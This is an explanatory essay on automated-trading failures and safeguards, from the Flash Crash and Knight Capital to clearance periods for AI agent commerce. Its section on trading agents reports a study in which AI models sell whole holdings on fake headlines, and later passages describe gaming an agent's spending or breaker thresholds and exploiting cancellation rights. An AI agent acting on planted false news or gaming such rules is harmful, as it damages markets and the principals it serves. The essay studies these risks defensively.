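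People still disagree about what caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues used the futures market's audit records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause it, since they had traded the same way on the three previous days. According to *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018), their 2017 article found that the rapid reselling still made the fall worse. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton saw no single culprit. The US government later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader who had placed orders he did not intend to fill, contributed to the crash, but other researchers consider it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused it.

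The role of the exchanges' rules is also disputed. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, but CME Group points out that orders went to other venues, where shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell to one cent. The SEC's chair also blamed differing rules across exchanges, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. The traders Berman's team interviewed disagreed. They said the slowdowns had not prevented them from trading, and that they had pulled back because prices were moving so fast that they no longer trusted their data.

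The best remedy depends partly on which explanation of the crash is correct. If the large sale was the main cause, a minimum price in one company's algorithm might have prevented the crash. But if the main cause was firms reacting to one another, the market needed a common pause. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require one across all share and futures markets. This proposal also suited CME, because its own pause had just worked.

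### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares. In July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old program called Power Peg, and a setting meant to activate the new code activated Power Peg instead. The program split each customer's order into smaller ones, but because of a change made years earlier, it no longer detected when the original order was complete and kept sending more.

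The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the regulator's case against Knight, describes what followed on 1 August. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions.

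From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before it cost anything. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read.

People noticed the problem soon after the market opened, so better alerts might have helped but would not have been enough. Senior staff could see a large position building up on the company's risk monitor. That monitor depended entirely on someone watching it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. It also had no connection to the software that sent orders. Engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but this made things worse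 because those servers then began running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router.

Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The firm's positions grew by $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second if the pace was steady. At that pace, an automatic stop set at $2 million would have tripped within about a second, and one set at $200 million in under a minute and a half.

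An automatic halt does not need to identify the cause of a problem. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered it. A program that counted both would have detected that a small number of customer orders were producing thousands of trades. It could have cut off the router without any information about Power Peg, giving people time to look for the fault.

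Knight had missed an earlier chance to add general controls. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. The company fixed that system but did not broadly consider how to stop other systems from sending bad orders for other reasons.

### Price spikes in under a second

Knight's staff had time to intervene, even if they did not use it well. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) that faster trading can create a new kind of market behaviour in which people cannot intervene. In their 2012 preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, they examined 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They found a change in behaviour below about 650 milliseconds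 for crashes and 950 for spikes, which they interpreted as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. Johnson's explanation, in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), is that trading programs crowd into the same behaviour and hit one part of the market together.

Other researchers attribute many of these events to more ordinary causes. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. US rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a trader can use a special type of order to sweep quickly through the worse prices on one exchange, even if another has better offers further down its list. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that a single order accounted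 for the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the similar events they studied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that many programs were reacting to one another.

More recent data favour the second explanation. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted price moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds in 100 heavily traded US stocks. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 moves came on one day, 28 January, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back, but the other 969 are still far more than the 2014 total. Most of the moves occurred near the opening and closing of the main trading session, when few orders are waiting. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that such moves result mainly from a brief shortage of orders, and that a person could trigger one as easily as a program.

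Which side is right makes little difference for accountability. A person who sends one oversized order into a thin market can start a price spike, but nobody can stop it once it begins. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of the events they studied almost fully reversed after a single trade, but fewer than 40% had recovered completely within 100 trades. Paulin and colleagues simulated how distress spreads between investment funds that own the same assets, and their results suggest that precautions set in advance may work better than reactions during a crash.

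### Who triggers each safeguard

The SEC's first response to the Flash Crash was a circuit breaker for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes on every US exchange. The breaker tripped for about a dozen stocks in its first few months. US exchanges now use a refined version called Limit Up-Limit Down. For large stocks, it prevents trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The band prevents trades at absurd prices, such as a penny, even without a pause. The pause gives buyers and sellers time to reconsider a larger move.

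The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers rather than exchanges. A broker must have controls that block clearly erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule was sensible and already in force when Knight failed, but Knight had complied with it poorly.

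A kill switch stops one trader from trading. European rules require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. A firm can let software trigger the switch or leave the decision to an employee.

| Safeguard | What trips it | Who triggers it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Up-Limit Down | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | The exchanges' software | Everyone's trading in one share, for five minutes |
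| CME's Stop Logic | Stop-loss orders would push the price too far | CME's software | Everyone's trades in one contract, for seconds |
| Market Access Rule | An order looks wrong or would exceed a preset limit | The broker's software | Orders from that broker or its customer |
| Kill switch | A trader's system appears to be out of control | The trading firm's staff or software | That firm's unexecuted orders |

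A manual kill switch is the only one of these controls that a person has to trigger, so an organisation that relies on it alone is in nearly the same position as Knight. It is still useful for faults that nobody set a threshold for, provided somebody has clear authority to use it before the cause is known.

The safeguards also differ in how trading resumes. CME's pause ended automatically after five seconds. When a trading firm's own system paused in 2010, its staff had to assess their data, losses and risks before restarting. Requiring human permission to restart lets people review the situation carefully while the exposure is no longer growing. But if many firms stop at once, everyone who depends on them has to wait.

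### Trading agents and a false headline

AI agents now trade shares for ordinary investors. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agent-run accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). In mid-2026, the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including the risk that they would make similar decisions at the same time. A survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer found that 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

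Wang and Saxena first examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. None of the seven designs with published code enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

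These are research prototypes, and none of the released code can place a real order. A company that connected one to a brokerage account might add the missing controls, and a US broker would have to apply its own controls under the Market Access Rule. The review therefore shows how much protection developers would get by copying these designs, which may be less than they assume.

Wang and Saxena tested how agents might behave by giving three AI models a stock's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and asking each to buy, sell or hold. Some prompts included an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they almost always sold the entire holding. They differed more when only the price changed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if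 its holding was already at a loss, while Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

The models were not much better at recognising real hoaxes. All three sold in every case after reading a fake press release that had wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 2000. They also saw a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Luna nearly always held its shares and asked for confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the post named Barack Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President". It had apparently memorised the original hoax, which would not help it recognise a new one.

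The third part of the study put these decisions into a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100 a share. Other traders bought the stock when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities that Wang and Saxena had measured for one of the models. A false headline then reached most of the agents. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200, it did so in 92% of runs. With 400 agents, it did so in every run, whichever model they followed.

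Speed accounts for much of the damage. When 400 agents sold some or all of their combined 120,000 shares within four minutes, the price fell by almost 10%. The price fell by only 2.6% when a single seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes in the same market with no agents present.

The researchers also tested two shocks without false news and compared several safeguards. Their "fast path" froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. Their hard limits capped each agent's position and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. Neither safeguard used the AI model. The table gives the average of the largest price falls with 400 DeepSeek agents.

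| Safeguard | False headline | Ten-minute sale | Larger crash from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause, modelled on Limit Up-Limit Down, never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell with the price, and the band moved down too. Under the rule as Wang and Saxena model it, a price that lost 1.9% of its value every minute would always stay inside the band, even though it would fall by more than 17% in ten minutes.

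The fast path worked because it was far more sensitive. In this calm simulated market, it could trip on a fall of less than a quarter of one percent. This sensitivity caused false alarms, which halted the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and the Gemini agents 2.4 times in an hour without any shock. Real shares often move by a quarter of one percent, so a usable threshold would have to allow for each share's normal movement. A looser threshold in the simulation still kept the falls within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

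In this experiment, only the stop needed to be quick, and using a faster model made the outside crash worse. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9% because they joined the selling sooner.

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible and which assumptions it depends on. When Wang and Saxena let Luna make live decisions in some runs, the market crashed as often as before. Mixing the three models did not prevent the headline crash either. Having each agent decide at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, helped considerably. Only 13% of the runs with 400 agents then crashed, although 97% still did with 600. Dividing each sale into smaller orders also raised the number of agents needed for a crash.

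The simulation does not show how likely such a crash is in a real market. It assumes that hundreds of agents own the same thinly traded share, read the same headline and sell everything. It has no high-frequency traders, who might buy from the agents or pull back as they did in 2010. Causing a crash in a market five times as deep would take about 1,500 agents. That is only 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but nobody knows whether that many would ever hold one small company's shares and follow the same model. The comparison between safeguards is more convincing than the crash rates, because the fast path and hard limits kept the agents from adding much to the fall in all 15 variations of the market.

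### Thresholds that backfire

A threshold can make a crash worse if crossing it causes more selling. Wang and Saxena tried replacing their hard limit with a stop-loss that sold an agent's shares after the same 3% loss. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price then fell by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and those agents' sales pushed more agents past theirs. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2010, when falling prices triggered investors' stop-loss orders while few people were buying. An automatic limit is therefore safer if it stops an agent from trading than if it makes the agent sell.

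Even a pure halt might speed up selling if traders can predict it. A shareholder who expects trading to stop at a 5% fall has a reason to sell at 4%, while trading is still open. Economists call this the magnet effect. It is more plausible for a long pause than for a five-second one. A private limit on one company's agent should not cause it, because outsiders cannot see how close the agent is to the limit.

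A dishonest party can also exploit a known threshold. If a buyer's agent can spend up to $500 on an order without approval, a seller can divide a $5,000 deal into eleven orders of about $455. A cap on total spending with each seller would catch this, and a cap on total spending across all sellers would catch a seller who also used several names. Someone could also trip a circuit breaker on purpose. For example, a seller who knew that the buyer's agent stopped after a burst of failed orders could cause a few failures to keep it from buying elsewhere.

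The attacker in the simulation posts one headline and does not adapt to the safeguards, so the simulation barely tests this kind of manipulation. Keeping thresholds private, or varying them slightly, would make them harder to exploit, but exchanges can hardly keep their rules secret from traders. Companies have more freedom. They can keep their circuit-breaker thresholds secret and tell sellers about the spending caps, which still work when everyone knows them.

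### Stopping agents without an exchange

An exchange can halt everyone who trades on it, and its software can monitor a price that matters to all of them. Commerce between AI agents often has no central halt or shared price. The marketplace where the buyer places 600 orders an hour could add similar controls, such as pausing a product category when its prices jump or suspending a seller's agent after a run of disputed orders. On the open internet, each principal can stop only its own agent. That may not be enough, since even regulated exchanges failed to contain the 2010 crash when they acted separately. Goods like printer paper are less vulnerable than shares, because a buyer who pauses for an hour rarely causes prices to collapse. The danger is greater where agents continually adjust their prices in response to one another.

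The broker's role is easier to reproduce than the exchange's. Wang and Saxena note that payment systems already apply spending limits, authentication and fraud checks to every payer, so an agent that someone has tricked into a bad purchase still faces controls it cannot override. A card issuer or wallet provider could refuse an agent's payments above a preset total, much as the Market Access Rule requires brokers to refuse orders that exceed preset limits. This would cover purchases on many websites without requiring any agreement among sellers. It would not stop an agent from committing its principal to pay later by invoice.

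The buyer can do a lot to limit losses on its own. Its agent normally places about ten orders a minute. Suppose a fault makes it place every order ten times, as Knight's router did on a far larger scale. A circuit breaker set at 30 orders a minute would stop it after about 18 seconds, with $1,500 committed. If the agent kept going for four hours, it would commit $1.2 million. If orders arrive roughly at random, a normal minute would almost never reach 30, so false alarms should be rare. The threshold would have to be higher if orders come in batches.

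That circuit breaker would not stop a fault that makes one order in twenty wrong, because the number of orders stays the same. A hard limit on total spending would at least limit the damage. If a person had to renew the agent's budget after every $250,000, slightly more than it commits in an eight-hour day, the fault that ran from Friday evening to Monday morning would stop after a little over eight hours, with an exposure of $250,000 instead of $1.92 million. The agent would also stop buying on a weekend when nothing was wrong, unless somebody was on duty to renew the budget.

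## Waiting periods and cancelled transactions

If a circuit breaker stops the buyer's agent after 18 seconds, the agent has already placed 30 orders, and a $250,000 budget could allow 5,000. Whether the buyer can cancel them depends on whether they are final. One purchase can pass through several systems that treat it as final at different times. The marketplace may treat an order as final once the seller's agent accepts it, while the bank transfer that pays for it becomes final hours later. A court can still order the seller to return the money after that, but the refund is a new payment and the original transfer stands.

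A wait can come before or after the two sides agree. If the buyer's software holds each order for an hour before sending it, a person can delete a bad one without the seller hearing of it, though the price may change in the meantime. If the agent sends the order immediately and the marketplace waits an hour before making the deal final, the seller may set stock aside but knows the deal could fall through. Without either delay, the buyer has to ask for a reversal after the deal is final, when the seller may already have shipped the goods. The later the correction, the more people have relied on the transaction. Stock exchanges have faced this problem because they sometimes cancel completed trades.

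### Cancelling trades at absurd prices

US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far enough from a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before it. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), an order approving new rules after the Flash Crash, describes the old ones. During normal trading hours, a trade qualified if its price was at least 10% off for shares worth up to $25, 5% off for shares worth up to $50, and 3% off for more expensive shares. If an event affected five or more stocks, the threshold was 10% for all of them. Officials could not cancel trades that fell short of these thresholds, but could choose a higher threshold on the day of the event.

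After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges agreed to cancel only trades at least 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m., shortly before the worst of the crash. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* counts 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, while one who had sold for $16.50 lost $23.50 a share. The exchange BATS later told the SEC that traders had to wait to learn which trades would be cancelled because deciding on the threshold took time.

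Cancellation can hurt a trader who made no mistake. Suppose two funds own the same assets and normally trade at $40 a share. In the crash, a trading firm buys 1,000 shares of one fund at $15 and sells 1,000 borrowed shares of the other at $30, expecting to make $15,000 when the prices come back together. The exchanges then cancel the purchase, because $15 is more than 60% below $40, but let the sale stand. The firm still owes the 1,000 shares it borrowed, and if it has to buy them at $40, it loses $10,000.

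Firms that expect this may stop buying just when a falling market needs buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' final report on what firms considered after their systems paused that afternoon. One concern was that cancelled trades would leave them "inadvertently long or short", meaning holding a one-sided bet. The regulators concluded that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to buy and sell. The evidence comes from the traders themselves, who also worried about false data, mounting losses and overloaded systems, so it is hard to tell how many would have kept trading if the cancellation rule had been clear.

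According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), CME had a preset "no bust" range for E-Minis of six points in either direction, so traders could know beforehand roughly which trades would not be cancelled. CME's five-second pause was meant to keep prices within that range.

For shares, the new rules of September 2010 took away most of the officials' choice of threshold.

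| Event | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far from the reference price |
|---|---|
| A circuit breaker pauses one stock | 10%, 5% or 3%, depending on the share price, measured from the price that triggered the pause |
| Errors in 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes, without a circuit breaker | 10% |
| Errors in 20 or more stocks within five minutes, without a circuit breaker | 30% |

In the larger events, officials could still pick a different reference price, and two of the nine groups that commented on the proposal feared this would keep the process arbitrary. BATS replied that the last trade is sometimes a poor benchmark, as it would be if that trade was itself part of a crash. Another commenter noted that a trader could exploit the fixed categories by causing an erroneous trade in one more stock, which would move the whole event from the 10% threshold to the 30% one. Another complaint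 was that the rule for paused stocks was too loose. If a $60 share falls 10% and trips the breaker at $54, the exchanges cancel only trades at about $52.38 or below, nearly 13% under the original price.

Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 tested the new approach. About 148 stocks were involved, according to IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six. KCUR (2012), a public radio station, reported the decision before the market closed. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that clear rules on cancellation had given the market certainty, in a statement reproduced by the law firm CMS in *SEC* (2012). The same rules left Knight with a loss of over $460 million.

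The number was so low because the rule applies to prices. Knight's router sent far too many orders, but most of them presumably executed at prices fairly close to the market's. A marketplace for AI agents that copied the rule would cancel an order for paper at $500 a carton instead of $50, but not an order for 5,000 cartons instead of 50 at a normal price per carton. To cover that mistake, the marketplace would need a second threshold for quantity, such as ten times the buyer's largest previous order. Sellers would have to know that threshold too, or a large but genuine order would look unsafe to them.

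### A refused cancellation in South Korea

On 12 December 2013, HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, lost 46.2 billion won, about $44 million, because of an error in the settings of its automatic option-pricing software. In the formula for interest, an employee had entered the number of days remaining divided by 0 instead of by 365. In one example from The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*, traders could sell an option for 32.5 points or buy it for 34.55, but HanMag's software then offered to sell it for 0.51 and to buy it for 62.65. The software had no maximum buying price or minimum selling price.

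Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that 143 seconds passed between HanMag's first bad order and the shutdown of the system. HanMag told the Korea Exchange that the trades were mistakes and asked it to hold the settlement, when money changes hands. The exchange refused and paid the other side the next day. The rules at the time allowed the price of a trade to change only if both parties agreed, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014).

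Most of the firms that profited gave the money back. Cassia Capital, a hedge fund that had made about 36 billion won, did not, and HanMag went bankrupt. The exchange had covered HanMag's debts from a fund that all its member brokers pay into, so firms uninvolved in the trades lost part of their contributions. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* notes that the exchange itself paid nothing.

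The Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation, which managed the bankruptcy, sued Cassia for an initial 10 billion won. Korean law lets a party cancel a contract it made by mistake, unless the mistake was grossly negligent. Even then, it can cancel if the other side knew about the mistake and exploited it. The courts found HanMag grossly negligent, so the case depended on whether Cassia had done so. The Deposit Insurance Corporation pointed out that Cassia had placed about 100 orders at prices so low that nobody would reasonably expect a trade, and called them traps for another trader's errors. But Cassia had submitted many of its orders before the market opened, and it traded in the same way before and after that day. It argued that such orders limited its losses if prices jumped. The courts ruled that a strange price alone does not prove that the other side knew of a mistake and exploited it.

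The Supreme Court upheld this in April 2023, more than nine years after the error. On the same day it confirmed that HanMag's estate owed the exchange 41.1 billion won. The exchange eventually recovered 3.4 billion of that. Korea had already changed its rules. Since 2016, the exchange has been able to grant relief for large erroneous trades at prices far from the market's, and brokers have had a kill switch. The regulator's original plan also included a punitive fee for anyone who requested relief, presumably so that firms would still take care to avoid mistakes.

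Speed explains little of the outcome. HanMag noticed the fault and stopped it faster than most companies could, and nearly a day remained before settlement, but nobody had the power to cancel the trades in that time. A threshold rule like the American one would have given the exchange that power, because an offer to sell at 0.51 was more than 98% below the market price.

The judgment also suggests how courts might treat AI agents' mistakes where no such rule exists. A principal that carelessly configured its agent could be unable to cancel the trade, and a seller whose agent had a standing offer could keep the profit because the agent had not reacted to the mistake. A seller whose agent detected the odd price and then quickly traded as much as possible would be in a weaker position, although a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, as Singapore's courts did in *Quoine v B2C2*.

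### Undoing one sale in a chain

HanMag's trades were at least easy to reverse in principle, because money and options are fungible. Sales of goods are harder to reverse, especially if the buyer no longer has the goods. Suppose company A's agent mistakenly sells B 1,000 cartons of paper for $5 each when the market price is $50. B resells them to C for $45 each, and C uses the paper. A week later, when the price has risen to $60, A discovers the mistake and asks the marketplace to undo its sale.

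B gets its $5,000 back but has no cartons to return. It has to buy 1,000 new ones for $60,000 after receiving only $45,000 from C, so it loses $15,000 because of A's mistake. A gets back paper that it can now sell for $10,000 more than a week earlier. The marketplace could also undo the second sale, but then an error in a deal C knew nothing about would force C to replace paper it has already used.

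The table shows the gain or loss under each remedy, compared with trading at the original market price of $50, assuming A can sell any returned paper at $60.

| Remedy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sales stand | −$45,000 | +$40,000 | +$5,000 |
| Undo the first sale only | +$10,000 | −$15,000 | +$5,000 |
| Undo both sales | +$10,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Keep the sales, raise A's price to $50 | $0 | −$5,000 | +$5,000 |
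| Keep the sales, B gives A its profit | −$5,000 | $0 | +$5,000 |

The last remedy is probably the fairest if B acted honestly. A pays a modest amount for its own mistake, B ends up where it started, and C does not have to be involved. Compensation also lets a forum divide the loss, which reversal does not. For instance, the forum could make B pay more if B knew that $5 was a mistake. After the Flash Crash, four of the groups that wrote to the SEC similarly asked the exchanges to correct the price of erroneous trades instead of cancelling them, so that firms would not suddenly lose one half of a hedged position.

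Compensation requires somebody to decide on the right price, which is easier for printer paper than for a custom software contract. It also requires B to be solvent and within the forum's reach. If B still has the cartons in its warehouse, returning them is simpler than arguing about their value. If B is a fraudster about to disappear, getting the goods back may be A's only remedy.

Agents make long chains of resales more likely, because B's agent could resell the paper within seconds and C's agent could do the same. A clearance period shortens the chain only if the marketplace also prevents B from reselling before the first sale is final. Otherwise, more deals will depend on the provisional sale, and an objection on the last day will disrupt all of them.

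### How long to wait, and who may object

Reid and colleagues propose clearance periods as a way to recover from purchases that a principal did not authorise. They also suggest that both agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before committing, which gives the principals something short to check. A clearance period helps only if somebody finds the unauthorised purchases before it ends.

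For the buyer with 600 orders an hour, a four-hour waiting period might be enough. A reviewer needs about two hours to check the random sample of 59 orders that would probably reveal a one-in-twenty fault. None of the roughly 1,200 orders placed since the fault began would be final by then, so the buyer could freeze them all and would have two more hours to investigate before the oldest cleared. The waiting period would let sampling prevent damage that it could otherwise only discover afterwards. But if the fault began at five on a Friday afternoon, the first bad orders would clear at nine that evening with nobody in the office. The period would have to count only working hours, or somebody would have to be on duty.

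Buyers can also use a right to cancel to profit from price changes. Suppose the price of a $50 carton is equally likely to rise or fall by $1 during the clearance period. A buyer's agent that cancels and reorders whenever the price falls saves an average of 50 cents a carton, at the seller's expense. Few human purchasing managers would bother to do this for a dollar, but an agent could do it hundreds of times an hour. Sellers would respond by charging everyone about 1% more. To prevent this, the marketplace could allow objections only for stated reasons, such as a wrong specification or a purchase beyond the agent's authority, or it could charge a fee for each cancellation, much as the Korean regulator planned.

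Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory transaction delays for a different problem, in which many agents respond to the same signal at once. A delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market is meant to slow feedback and give providers, regulators and other agents time to respond. But if 400 agents decide to sell at noon and the rules delay them all by ten minutes, 400 sales still arrive together at 12:10. The delay helps if the agents were reacting to a false headline and somebody corrects it in those ten minutes. Otherwise, varying the delay from agent to agent should work better, because it spreads the sales out, as staggered decisions did in the simulated stock market.

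Since October 2024, rules in the United Kingdom have let a bank delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and needs the time to make enquiries. Nearly all payments still go through at normal speed, so the rules disrupt commerce little. But a delay requires the bank to suspect fraud, and a faulty agent that buys the wrong grade of paper from a regular supplier gives it no reason to. The bank also needs to contact the customer, not just the agent, because a deceived agent would probably confirm that the payment was genuine.

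Some blockchains use a waiting period during which software raises any objections. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain and then posts the results there. The main chain accepts the results unless somebody proves an error during a challenge window, typically about a week, and withdrawals to the main chain wait until the window closes. Only one honest participant has to run a program that checks the results, because a single valid proof of an error is enough to reject them. Computers can check the results in much less than a week, and most of the window is a safety margin in case an attacker blocks the challenge or people need to intervene.

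This approach works because the rollup's rules are exact. Software can prove that a balance is wrong, but not that a company wanted a different kind of paper. A marketplace for agents could still use the approach for the exact parts of a mandate, such as a spending limit or a list of approved suppliers, and have people review the rest.

### The DAO theft of 2016

The best-known case of a waiting period defeating a theft is that of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. To withdraw their money, investors had to split off into a "child DAO" and go through several waiting periods and votes. In Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), a computer scientist then at Cornell University recalls that this procedure was the first thing to alarm him before the theft, because he feared it would distort investors' incentives.

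On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a mistake in the code for splitting the fund. The code sent out an investor's ether before reducing the investor's balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same ether repeatedly. Digital AI Finance, an online course, puts the loss at 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million and about 30% of the fund. But the ether went into a child DAO, and the attacker could not withdraw it from there for about four weeks.

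People noticed the theft the same day because every transaction on Ethereum is public. Osterrieder (2025) gives a timeline of the response. On 18 June, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a change to the network's software that would freeze the stolen ether. Developers abandoned it before the end of the month because it would have exposed the network to a different attack. The remaining option was a hard fork, which would change the network's rules to move the ether out of the attacker's reach. Each computer on the network would have to adopt the new rules. Someone writing as the attacker objected in an open letter that the code had allowed the withdrawals and that the contract was binding.

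The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. The four weeks were over by then, but the attacker apparently still had to complete further steps before withdrawing anything. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that the fork moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. This was far more than the attacker had taken, because volunteers had used the same flaw to move much of the remaining money to safety. Roughly 85% of miners, who run the computers that process transactions, were using the new version at the time. A minority kept using the old one, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

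The delay applied to every split, so it worked without anyone having to recognise the theft first. It was also long enough for the first remedy to fail and a second to succeed. A one-day wait would have been nearly useless, even though people had discovered the theft within hours. But the extra time would not have helped if most of the network had refused to change the rules. HanMag's error was just as obvious, but its request failed because no authority was willing to act.

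Few businesses could get similar help. Most Ethereum users would not rewrite its history over an agent's $50,000 mistake, and with good reason, since every such rescue makes other people's payments less final. A marketplace that wants its clearance period to work for ordinary errors has to decide beforehand who can cancel a deal and on what evidence. The wait also hurt honest investors, who could not quickly withdraw their money from a fund that had just lost nearly a third of it.

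### Delays that give people no time

Exchanges also use deliberate delays that are too short for a person to notice. The US stock exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that slows them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), which gives the exchange time to update certain orders when prices change elsewhere. Without the delay, a very fast trader could see the new price first and trade against an order that still reflected the old one.

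In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change. Most exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so a trader who is a microsecond faster than its rivals can take the whole profit from a piece of news. The three economists studied brief price gaps between the E-Mini and a fund that tracks the same share index. In 2005, a typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds. Traders spent heavily on faster equipment, and by 2011 a typical gap lasted seven milliseconds, but the profit from each gap had hardly changed.

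They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. A trader who is one microsecond faster than a rival gains almost nothing, because the two traders' orders nearly always land in the same batch. Traders therefore have to compete by offering a better price.

Either measure may make a market fairer, but neither gives a person time to review orders. The buyer's agent places an order every six seconds on average, so 60 of these auctions would take place between one order and the next. Batching helps oversight only when the interval is long enough for a person to read each batch. For example, the buyer could collect its agent's orders for an hour and show a manager the totals before sending them. A summary by product would reveal an order for 5,000 cartons or 600 orders for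 the same item, but probably not a few wrong specifications. One person could review the summary in a few minutes, and the buyer could set this up without the seller's agreement.

### Why sellers and buyers avoid slow marketplaces

Sellers lose very little interest by waiting. If a clearance period postpones a $50 payment by a day, a seller who borrows at 10% a year loses about 1.4 cents. Depending on the goods, the delay can do other harm. A day hardly matters for printer paper, but could be serious for fresh fish or a hotel room that night. A clearance period would make no sense for most of the machine payments on the Base blockchain, because the paying agent needs the service immediately. Those payments also need a delay least, because each mistake costs so little.

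Even a minor delay can lose an exchange business if a rival does not impose one. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns may have driven orders to faster exchanges and made the falls worse, though the CFTC and SEC noted in their preliminary report that others thought the slowdowns had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The rules also favoured speed. If an exchange repeatedly failed to answer orders within one second, other exchanges could stop sending orders to it, and two did this to NYSE Arca, a sister exchange, minutes before the crash. IEX could become a full exchange in 2016 only after the SEC accepted that a delay of less than a millisecond still counted as immediate.

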